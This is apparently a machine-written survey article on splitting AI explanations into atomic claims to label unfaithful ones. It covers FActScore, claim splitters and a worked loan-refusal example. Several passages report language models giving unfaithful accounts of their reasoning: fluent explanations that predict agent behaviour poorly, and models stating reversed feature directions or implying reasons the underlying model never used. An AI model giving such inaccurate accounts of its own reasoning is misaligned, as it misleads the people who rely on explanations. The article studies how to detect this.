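# Splitting a Model's Explanation into Single Claims to Label Which Are Unfaithful

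## What it means to label the claims in a model's explanation

Machine-learning models that refuse loans, answer questions or predict diseases often come with written explanations of their outputs. A chatbot can explain its own answer, and a language model can also explain the output of another program, for instance by turning the numbers behind a credit score into a letter for the applicant. Some explanations describe a model's internal state instead of its output. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in words, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that description. An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds internally at one layer and one word position.

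Explanations can take forms other than sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies free-text explanations, highlights (marks on the input words that mattered most) and chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer). Highlights contain no claims to separate, but written explanations usually contain several, and some can be right while others are wrong. Readers therefore need a label on each claim to know which ones to rely on.

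The usual way to produce such labels comes from factuality evaluation, where researchers split long machine-written texts, such as biographies, into small statements and check each one against a source. FActScore (2023) is the best-known method. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies the technique to explanations of a model's predictions. These are harder to check because their statements are about a model, and usually no text exists that could confirm or refute them, as an encyclopedia often can for statements about a person.

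### Faithful, supported or plausible

A bank's refusal letter might claim that the applicant's low income contributed to the rejection. Someone who marks this claim "correct" may mean that it is faithful, that it has source support, or only that it is plausible. The claim is faithful if the model did use income and the low figure pushed it towards rejection. It has source support if a given text, such as a file of the model's scores, states or implies it. It is plausible if it seems sensible to a reader, which it may do whatever the model did, because banks do care about income.

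Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. They also rule out using human-provided correct answers to the task, because those reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They expect no explanation to be strictly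 faithful, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree. Labelling claims is one way to do this within a single text, although Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind degrees of faithfulness across models, tasks and inputs.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two properties can diverge. In its experiment, a language model explained the moves of trained agents in Crafter, an open-world game. An evaluator model used each explanation to predict what the agent would do in altered situations, and the researchers then ran the agent to check. Explanations from a language model alone scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of the predictions came true. When the model reflected on its own draft, this rose to 18%. The benchmark has only 41 scenarios, but the gap is large.

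Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether it is right about the world. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu under which a sound argument for an answer isn't necessarily a faithful explanation, because the model may have reached the answer some other way. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a precise finding of faithfulness is only about the model and cannot by itself establish how the phenomenon works. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, requires lenders to disclose the actual reason for a credit denial, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it bears on creditworthiness (*Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on denial notices). An honest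 notice of that kind is faithful but not very plausible.

Source support causes the most confusion, partly because research on summaries normally uses "faithful" to mean that the source document supports the text. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for instance, counts a summary sentence as faithful only if the source supports every subclaim in it.

The source for checking an explanation is often a table. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns each input feature a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down, averaged over combinations of features. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) check written explanations against SHAP tables. They acknowledge that agreement with a table is evidence about the model only if the table itself is faithful. Kim and colleagues treat SHAP as potentially noisy evidence, and if a table is wrong about the model, a claim can match the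 table and still be false.

A single system can also use the same labels for two different tests. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), a program compares numerical claims with the data, while a language model assesses the "logical plausibility" of more abstract claims against the data. Both tests label claims "verified" or "contradicted", so a user who sees only the label cannot tell which test produced it.

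### The procedure in four steps

Written out for an explanation $E$, the method taken over from factuality evaluation runs as follows.

1. Split $E$ into claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The splitter may be a person, a program or a prompted language model, and it aims for atomic claims, each holding one assertion that someone can judge on its own. Problems of unit size and of compound sentences enter here. So do implied claims, which a reader would take from the text although no sentence states them. The splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026), written for descriptions of images, forbids added inferences, so an implied claim never reaches the list.
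2. Make each claim readable on its own. "Her age played no part" becomes "The applicant's age played no part in the rejection of her application." The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets the standard that a claim's meaning in isolation must match its meaning in context. Rewriting can break that match by dropping or adding something. A denial notice may list just "length of residence", and only the heading above the list makes those words a reason for the denial.
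3. Test each claim and label it. The confusion of faithfulness with source support or plausibility does its damage at this step. Reasons that count only together also cause trouble here, because a test of one reason at a time can misjudge them.
4. Combine the labels, if the purpose calls for one score. With $f(c_i) = 1$ for a faithful claim and $0$ for an unfaithful one, the mean rule gives $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(c_i)$ and the minimum rule gives $\min_i f(c_i)$, which is $0$ as soon as one claim fails. The mean depends on $n$, and so on the splitter.

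Kim and colleagues apply the first three steps to explanations almost literally. Their system, FAX, parses a draft explanation into atomic claims about the agent's behaviour, such as that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. To test this claim, FAX can remove the iron-related features from the game state and run the agent again. It labels the claim refuted if the action stays the same, corroborated if the action changes as the claim predicts, and inconclusive if the test is invalid or ambiguous. FAX also checks claims about the input, such as whether a resource that the draft describes as missing is absent from the state, which needs no rerun. With this verification, the share of correct predictions rose to 46%. That figure measures how well the finished explanations predict behaviour, not the share of their claims that are true.

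The same reasoning applies to explanations of internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on an account of causal explanation in which an explanation's content is a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the explained state. On this account, a useful check must be able to refute the explanation, and it must be one that the model writing the explanation could not have adapted to during training.

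### One refusal, split three ways

A bank's model turns down an application and gives this explanation:

> I rejected the application because the applicant's income is low and her debts are high. Her age played no part.

Her income is in fact low and her debts are high. But suppose the model uses only debts, rejecting anyone who owes more than a certain amount. Changing the income or age in her application would not change the decision, while reducing her debts below that amount would reverse it. How much of the explanation is unfaithful?

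| Split | Units | Unfaithful | Mean rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The two sentences as written | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Input facts plus the age claim | Her income is low. Her debts are high. Her age played no part in the rejection. | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal claims | Her low income contributed to the rejection. Her high debts contributed to the rejection. Her age played no part in the rejection. | 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 0 |

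Every row labels the same text from the same model. Labelling by sentence catches the error but also marks the true reason, debts, as unfaithful. Labelling the causal claims, which state that something influenced the output (or, for age, that it did not), shows exactly which claim is wrong. The middle row shows no error because "her income is low" is an input fact, a claim about what the application contains. It is true whatever the model did. Strictly speaking, it cannot be faithful or unfaithful, since it reports nothing about the model. A labeller who marks it faithful has checked it against the application form, which tests source support rather than faithfulness.

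The middle row leaves out the word "because" from the sentence. Cutting at "and" is safe when the word merely joins two statements, since the whole is true exactly when both parts are. LibreTexts' *Because as a two place operator* notes that a sentence of the form "q because p" entails both p and q. But p and q can both be true while the causal claim is false. *A Logic for ‘Because’* (Schnieder, 2011) accordingly treats "because" as an explanatory connective, separate from truth-functional ones such as "and". A splitter that removes "because" can turn a false causal claim into a true input fact, so the labels no longer show the error even though the explanation is just as misleading.

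Common definitions of a good split do not reliably prevent this. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim hold at most one assertion, that the list cover the meaning of the sentence and keep every entity, and that no two claims repeat each other. The input facts in the middle row hold one assertion each, keep the applicant, her income and her debts, and do not overlap. They fail only the requirement to cover the sentence's meaning, which is the hardest of the four to check mechanically. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) acknowledges that the definition of "atomic" is contentious, and calls a claim indivisible if it cannot be broken down further without losing meaning. By that definition, "her low income contributed to the rejection" is already atomic, and a splitter should not divide it.

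Real explanations show the same gap between the two kinds of claim. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the direction of every influence in their SHAP tables, inverted the order of importance, and had four language models write explanations from the spoiled tables. Judged against the original tables, the stated input values were still right about 98% of the time or more. The stated directions were right only 15 to 31% of the time. Anyone who had labelled the input facts alone would have passed a set of explanations built to be wrong. (The directions might have been expected to fare even worse. The researchers suspect that the language models sometimes restored a direction because the reversed one made no sense, which is plausibility at work again.)

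False claims also appear without sabotage. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write to people whom a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, had classified unfavourably. On German loan data, gpt-4o-mini gave 96.1% of the feature values correctly but only 60.5% of the directions (whether a feature counted for or against the person), again by comparison with a SHAP table. The gap was much smaller for claude-sonnet-4-6, which scored 98.9% and 98.0%. Across all the models, most of the wrong directions presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable result. In data on employees, one to five years of work experience was favourable in every instance, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability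 and commitment. That explanation is plausible and states the person's experience correctly, but its causal claim is false according to the SHAP table.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction in its labelling rule for decisions by language models. A response counts as citing an attribute if it dismisses the attribute as "not a factor", but not if it only repeats the attribute from the input. The sentence about age in the loan example would therefore count as citing age.

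### The claim that nothing else mattered

Readers also tend to assume that a list of reasons is complete. The loan explanation names income and debts, so most readers will conclude that nothing else mattered, although no sentence contains that claim. BankersOnline, a trade site for bank staff, warns lenders that an applicant is likely to think an unmentioned weakness was not a weakness. The US rule partly supports the applicant's reading, because under the CFPB's commentary a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial.

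In the example, the implied claim that nothing else mattered is true, because the model used only the applicant's debts. If the model had also marked her down for her postcode, the three causal claims would keep their labels and the count would stay at 1 of 3 unfaithful. With the implied claim listed as a fourth unit, the count would go from 1 of 4 to 2 of 4. An omitted factor can therefore leave every label unchanged unless someone has written down the implied claim. Testing that claim is laborious because it involves every other input the model received, whereas testing "her low income contributed" requires changing only one.

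An explanation can also imply a reason without stating it. Van den Bulck and colleagues kept students' health out of a model that assigned remedial classes, and told the language models so. One resulting letter still told a student that their health was rated very bad, which "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". Literally, this is a correct input fact followed by a reasonable remark about schooling. But a student who read it as the reason for the remedial classes would come away with a false causal claim.

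## Atomic facts: the FActScore method and what changes when only the splitter changes

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that whole sentences were too coarse a unit for judging machine-written biographies. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. Earlier researchers had either labeled such sentences partially supported, which is subjective, or required every piece to be supported. Under the stricter rule, a biography scores 0 whether two-thirds or a tenth of it is right.

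### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A program splits a biography into sentences and gives each one to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and several worked examples. The definition doesn't specify what counts as one piece, so in practice that depends on the examples.

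One of the examples splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight facts. The first is that he became an astronaut. The next four repeat this, each adding one detail: he belonged to the third group of astronauts, someone selected the group, NASA selected it, and the selection happened in 1963. The last three build up his role as a back-up pilot in a similar way.

In nested lists like this, some errors make more facts fail than others. One of the eight facts would fail if only the year were wrong, but four would fail if Collins had belonged to the second group instead of the third, because four of them mention the third group. To avoid this, Min and colleagues told their human labellers to judge what each fact adds. In their example, someone won an Academy Award in 2013, but the biography mentions a Grammy. The labeller should reject "He won the Grammy Award" and accept "He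 won the Grammy Award in 2013", since the year is right. The second claim is false on its own, so its label makes sense only alongside the first.

Another instruction covers connections lost in splitting. A biography might place Marie Curie at the Sorbonne while she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the splitter might list only the claim that she was at the Sorbonne. Labellers can see the original sentence, so they must reject that claim if she was there only at some other time, even though it is literally true. The automated version of FActScore gives the checking model only the single fact, usually with some Wikipedia passages, so the model doesn't see the word "while". An automated check of "her income is low" would miss the lost "because" in the loan example for the same reason.

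For a biography $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, here Wikipedia, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the mean rule, with source support in place of faithfulness. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers.

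Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, human annotators corrected its lists, and a second group labelled each fact. The average number of facts per biography ranged from 26 to 41 across the three systems. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

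Besides "supported" and "not supported", the labellers could mark a fact "irrelevant" because it was off topic or because it depended on an earlier fact that was unsupported. For example, if Ylona Garcia never appeared in a certain programme, it doesn't matter whether the programme is a TV show. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. By the published percentages, leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%. Explanations contain dependent claims too. A refusal letter could state that the model flagged a missing payslip and that this flag outweighed the applicant's savings. If the model never flagged the payslip, the labeller has to decide whether the letter contains one unfaithful claim or two.

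The formula also rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well. Even so, about 70% of the disagreements between labellers were about facts whose support was debatable, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" because he had produced one music video. Min and colleagues warn against using the score for nuanced or debatable claims. Labellers are likely to disagree more about a claim like "The model relied mainly on debts" than about a date of birth.

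### A good score can hide bad labels

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic estimators, for which they report an error rate below 2%. This error rate is the gap between the estimated score and the human one. It can be small even when individual labels are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out.

In FActScore's tests on ChatGPT's biographies, the estimator that came closer to the human score was worse at picking out unsupported facts. It used a small LLaMA model and came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score, but its F1 for unsupported facts was only 70.5. (F1 combines the share of flagged facts that are unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that get flagged; 100 is perfect.) An estimator that used ChatGPT as the checker reached an F1 of 80.2 but missed the human score by 6.8 points. The first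 is better for comparing models, and the second is better for finding which sentence of an explanation to disbelieve. Both F1 scores were measured on lists of facts that humans had already corrected.

The annotators made these corrections often, splitting InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so they found the facts too fine more often than too coarse. The automatic version uses the uncorrected lists, which Min and colleagues judged close enough to human ones. Other researchers have since tested how much the choice of list matters.

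### The same biographies through six splitters

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the splitter's influence with a made-up sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and was not a food critic. Depending on which claims the splitter extracts, the sentence can be scored as entirely correct, half correct or entirely wrong.

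| Claims on the list | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a mathematician. | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Babbage was a French mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Babbage was a mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher. Babbage was a food critic. Babbage was French. | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The first list has poor coverage because it leaves out most of the sentence, including both errors. The second has poor atomicity because it combines each true description with a false one in the same claim. A reader can identify the wrong words only from the third list.

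To see whether this happens with real text, Wanner and colleagues ran six splitters on biographies released by Min and colleagues, in which 12 language models had each written about the same 500 people. Five of the splitters were prompts for a language model. The sixth, PredPatt, is a program that uses a sentence's grammar to extract its verbs and their arguments, which a language model then rewrites as readable sentences. The FActScores changed with the splitter even though the biographies stayed the same.

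The number of claims also changed a great deal. A prompt from WiCE, a project on checking Wikipedia sentences, produced about 20 claims per biography, while the splitter that Wanner and colleagues designed produced 43.5. To build it, they split FActScore's worked examples again by hand, following Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so that each claim states a property of one individual or a relation between two. "Individuals" include events and states, so a claim that a low income caused a rejection still counts as atomic.

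The wording of the instruction made little difference. Two of the prompts used the same worked examples under different instructions and produced similar numbers of claims, and for one sentence about the mathematician John Nash they produced identical lists. Reducing the fixed examples from seven to one added 1.3 claims per biography and left the score almost unchanged. How finely the examples split sentences did matter, so anyone who reports a share of unfaithful claims should publish the examples along with the instruction.

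Some of this variation is deliberate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that published splitting prompts are designed for different qualities, including precision, coverage, atomicity and claims that a checker can verify. Wanner and colleagues argue that the most trustworthy FActScore comes from the best splitter, so users need a way to tell which splitter is best.

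### Errors that the splitter adds

DecompScore is the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentence they came from. A language model judges this by comparing each claim with its sentence. The splitter introduced with DecompScore scored 42.3, PredPatt 29.2, and the WiCE prompt 20.0.

PredPatt, a grammar-based splitter, also had the worst fidelity: the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". This figure should not stand for the method in general, because other splitters did better. Only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims from Wanner and colleagues' splitter failed the same check, as did 0.2 of about 20 from the WiCE prompt.

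Prompted splitters can still make mistakes, and one of FActScore's worked examples contains one. The original sentence calls Collins the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the claims derived from it is that he served as the pilot for Gemini 7. A back-up pilot doesn't fly the mission, so a checker would rightly reject the claim, and the error would count against the biography even though the biography doesn't contain it.

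Explanations are open to the same injustice. "Her age played no part" is true of the model in the loan example. If the splitter drops the negation and lists "Her age played a part in the rejection", an intervention on age will refute the claim, and the explanation will receive an "unfaithful" label for its most accurate sentence. Suppose a share $q$ of the listed claims are strays that the explanation never made, a share $v$ of the strays fail the test, and a share $u$ of the genuine claims fail it. The measured share of unfaithful claims is then

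$$(1-q)\,u + q\,v.$$

With PredPatt's rate of stray claims ($q = 0.14$), a completely faithful explanation could appear up to 14% unfaithful. Stray claims that happen to be true can also make an explanation appear more faithful than it is, because they lower the proportion of claims that are real failures.

On biographies, claims that the original sentence didn't support mostly lowered the FActScore. When Wanner and colleagues removed them, the score rose or stayed level in all but 4 of 84 comparisons, and it never fell by more than 0.2%. They recommend filtering out such claims routinely. The filter takes little compute and needs no access to the model under study, so there is little reason to skip it for explanations.

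*VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports fewer serious problems in a manual inspection of 120 text segments and the claims derived from them. Eleven segments (9%) had a problem. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the split was incomplete, in two a pronoun still referred to something outside the claim, and one produced uninformative claims. The inspection found no invented claims and no omissions. These figures aren't directly comparable with PredPatt's 86%, because they count segments judged by people, while PredPatt's figure counts claims judged by a language model. But both suggest that invented claims are now a smaller worry than small shifts in meaning.

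*VetScore* also corrected the faulty splits and scored the segments again. The combined score of an affected segment moved by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. That change is negligible for a benchmark average, but it matters more to a customer whose refusal letter is among the 9% affected.

### Fidelity is only one of four checks

DecompScore is an imperfect guide to splitting explanations because it counts supported claims without subtracting repeats. Nested lists like the one about Collins can therefore score higher than plain ones. Wanner and colleagues also read sample lists to check atomicity and coverage, and there they complain that nested claims make errors harder to locate.

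Input facts are a bigger problem. The explanation "I rejected the application because the applicant's income is low" supports the claim "the applicant's income is low", so that claim passes any fidelity check and the filter keeps it. A splitter that lists both the input fact and the causal claim scores one point higher than a splitter that lists only the causal claim. Only a separate coverage check can catch a splitter that lists the input fact but omits the causal claim.

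*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* scores each claim for fidelity, clarity and whether anyone could verify it, but scores the list as a whole for coverage and the absence of repeats. This division makes sense because you can't tell from a single claim what is missing from the others.

Atomicity is harder to score because people must first agree on a correct list of claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* provides such a list for Chinese, with 4,956 claims that annotators wrote for 500 answers. Each claim had to be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be worth verifying and be readable without its context. Given three worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of about 11 for exact matches with the human claims. A small Llama model trained on 350 of the annotated answers scored 41, or about 66 when near-identical wording counted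 as a match. Exact matching is harsh because two people could word the same claim differently. Still, a model that is only prompted evidently doesn't split answers where these annotators did.

The fourth check, whether each claim makes sense alone, is in tension with atomicity. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit because they may lack the context a checker needs to interpret them. They propose "molecular facts", which should meet two criteria: decontextuality (how well the fact stands alone) and minimality (how little information the splitter added to achieve that). Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze describe the same tension in *DnDScore*, since making an isolated fact readable on its own means putting information back in.

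When a claim from an explanation is reworded to be clear on its own, the added context can introduce another reason. "The income figure tipped the balance" is unclear alone. "The low income figure tipped the balance against an applicant with high debts" is clear, but a labeller may reject it because of the debts, even though the original claim was about income. "The low income figure tipped the balance towards rejection" is better by the minimality criterion because it identifies the decision without adding anything about its other causes.

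### Smaller units do not always give better verdicts

A good reason to split claims into small units is that a checker given a whole claim may accept it when the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third. *CREDENCE* describes this failure, and the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found it in practice, where composite statements were accepted on partial evidence. Splitting exposes the contradicted part, but the final verdict then depends on how the labels are combined. *CREDENCE* describes its rule as a majority vote in one passage and as rejection after a single refuted part in another. These rules give opposite verdicts on a claim with one refuted part out of three.

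Yet experiments have not found that finer splitting is reliably better. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check six sets of news summaries. They compared checking summaries whole, by sentence, or in smaller units based on the roles words play around a verb. They measured agreement with human verdicts on the summaries by balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad summaries equal weight, so guessing scores 50.

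| Source text shown to the checker | Whole summary | Sentences | Smaller than a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 72.3 | 76.4 | not tested |
| Several relevant sentences | not tested | 76.1 | 73.3 |
| One sentence at a time | not tested | 75.1 | 71.4 |

Splitting summaries into sentences worked better than scoring them whole, but splitting the sentences further brought no more gain. On one of the datasets, scored by correlation with human ratings, sentences and smaller units performed almost equally. Glover and colleagues also found that changing the scoring formula while keeping the same units raised accuracy from 69.0 to 75.1, which is more than the difference between sentences and smaller units in either row.

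In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked for the cause of such mixed results by pairing three splitters with checkers of different strength. On the WiCE data, the weaker checker, AlignScore, rose from 54.8 to 56.9 in balanced accuracy when FActScore's prompt split each text into about four claims. The stronger checker, MiniCheck, fell from 80.0 to 71.1 on the same claims. The other two splitters also lowered MiniCheck's accuracy, but by less.

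Their explanation is a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for the simpler claims after splitting. Let $e_r$ be the error from one search for evidence, and $E$ the combined error from splitting and from searching once per claim. The gain from splitting is

$$A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

With invented values of 0.05 for $e_r$ and 0.15 for $E$, a weak checker that is 70% accurate on the original and 85% accurate on simple claims rises from 0.67 to 0.72. A strong checker that is 88% accurate on the original and 90% accurate on simple claims drops from 0.84 to 0.77. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two errors separately, so the formula is a plausible but untested account of their results.

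They tested its main prediction by building texts from one to nine claims taken from Bing Chat answers and having GPT-4o cut each text into a set number of pieces. For a text with one claim, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 with no cuts to 0.85 with nine pieces. For a text with five claims, it rose from 0.75 uncut to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of pieces was never larger than the number of claims in the text. These results are a reason to be suspicious of a splitter that produces nine claims from a two-sentence explanation, although sentences in real explanations may contain more claims than the ones in this test.

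Much of the lost accuracy comes from bad splits. On chatbot answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as a checker fell from 65.3 without splitting to 57.9 with FActScore's prompt. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in the splits and redo them, accuracy rose to 67.0. The type of error depended on the splitter's purpose. FActScore's prompt tended to cut too finely, while VeriScore, a later method that lists only verifiable claims, tended to leave out context.

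Other studies have similar findings. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers. It advises against splitting until there is a clear benefit, because splitting takes two to four times as much computation. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because some of them drew the model towards side issues. However, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, generally got better results from claims than from sentences. Their method looks for likely errors by comparing a model's answer with other answers it gives to the same prompt. Agreement between those answers wouldn't establish faithfulness, since a model can give the same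 wrong account of itself every time.

### Applying the results to explanations

None of these experiments split a model's explanation of its own answer or of an internal state. Some of the results still apply to such explanations because they don't depend on what the text is about. A score calculated as a share of claims changes when the list of claims changes, and a splitter's mistake counts against whoever wrote the text.

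The finding that finer units often fail to help is less transferable. Glover and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and *MiniCheck* all measured whether the combined labels gave the right verdict on a longer text. A reader who wants to know which reason in an explanation is false needs more than a correct verdict on the whole. Sentence units scored best for news summaries, but in the loan example the sentence label marks the true reason as false along with the false one. No result above shows that sentences are good enough for locating errors.

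The trade-off would also differ for explanations. Much of the noise in fact-checking comes from searching for documents, which an intervention on a model doesn't require. But interventions have their own noise, because a changed input may be unrealistic or may alter two things at once. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that, on one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each claim came with its own evidence, and did almost nothing when every claim got the evidence for the whole. The counterpart for explanations would be a separate intervention for each causal claim. Splitting an explanation into ten claims and then judging them all by one overall test of the model would probably gain little.

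Losing the connections between facts probably does more harm in a model's explanation than in a biography, because the facts that remain describe the input, not the model. Hu and colleagues list missing causal, comparative and contrastive links among the errors that turned correct verdicts into wrong ones, but their chart counts these together with other omissions, so it doesn't show how often a lost "because" was the error.

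Finally, FActScore does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place. The biography can get a perfect score if every fact it states is correct. In the loan example, the score would likewise not detect that an explanation left out the postcode.

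## Published extraction prompts applied to one explanation

In the loan example, a model that uses only debts gives both income and debts as its reasons and rules out age. Splitters following different published prompts would extract different claims from that explanation. The comparison below is an illustration worked out by hand. Nobody ran the prompts on this text, and a language model following them might return different lists.

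Nobody designed these prompts for a model's account of itself, either. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extracts facts from a model's reasoning and rewards or penalises the words that state them, to train language models to reason without false facts. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) splits up what people say in public debates to measure how much each contribution adds. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), checks texts against a source document. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) does the same for summaries. Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), prepares chatbot answers for fact-checking. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026)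 lists the claims in an answer to see how many remain when the model has to avoid commas or some other common feature of its writing.

The table gives one reasonable list for each prompt, or two where the prompt leaves a real choice. Each claim about the model has the label a perfect test would give it. Input facts count as passed, as they would for a labeller who checked them against the application.

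| Prompt | Claims obtained | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, FARCA | The model rejected the application. The applicant's income is low. Her debts are high. Her age played no part. | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Chen and colleagues, CIG | The four claims in the FARCA list. Her low income contributed to the rejection. Her high debts contributed to the rejection. Nothing else contributed (implied). | 1 of 7 (14%) |
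| Oukelmoun and colleagues, HallDetect | The two sentences as written. | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, short list | The model rejected the application. Her low income contributed. Her high debts contributed. Her age played no part. | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, stretched to eight | The short list. She has an income. Her income is low. She has debts. Her debts are high. | 1 of 8 (13%) |
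| Metropolitansky and Larson, Claimify, if the first sentence seems clear | The model rejected the application. Her low income contributed. Her high debts contributed. Her age played no part [in the rejection]. | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Metropolitansky and Larson, Claimify, if the first sentence seems ambiguous | Her age played no part [in the rejection]. | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Oomen and colleagues, HalluTree | The model rejected the application because her income is low. The model rejected the application because her debts are high. Her age played no part in the rejection. | 1 of 3 (33%) |

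Exactly one claim fails in every list that includes the false reason. The rest of the variation comes from how many other claims each list contains.

### What the splitter drops

Xie and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to remove "reasoning steps, and discourse connectors" and to return an empty list for a sentence of pure reasoning. This suits their checker, which compares each fact with passages from Wikipedia. Those passages can confirm where someone was born but not why a model moved from one thought to the next. In a refusal letter, though, "because" is a connector that introduces a reasoning step, so both causal claims about income and debts are removed and only the input facts remain. A splitter might also treat the sentence about age as reasoning, but the unfaithful share would still be zero.

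Each extracted fact must come with the exact words that express it, and the system discards any fact whose words it can't find in the text. During training it located the words for about 98.3% of facts. That figure doesn't measure what the list leaves out. The system could easily locate the words for "the applicant's income is low" and "her debts are high", but marking them in the explanation would leave "because" unmarked, which makes the omission easy to see. Checking the unmarked words would be an easy safeguard for any method of splitting explanations.

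Xie and colleagues also provide some evidence that labels below the sentence level are useful. The average score on four tests of factual accuracy fell from 25.36 to 24.40 when they applied a sentence's average signal to all its words instead of matching each fact's signal to its own words. The difference is small and concerns facts about the world, but it comes from locating errors, which the experiments on whole-text verdicts did not measure.

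A system can also keep the reasoning and test it separately. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the working notes of AI research agents into claims. If the retrieved documents don't support a claim, the system checks whether it fits claims that passed earlier, and counts it as fabricated only if it doesn't. Two annotators labelled about 8,800 units from 20 research runs and agreed well (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). In the loan example, this approach would keep the claim that low income contributed. But the claim could pass because it fits the earlier statement that her income is low, which is no evidence that the model used income.

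### How far the wording may change

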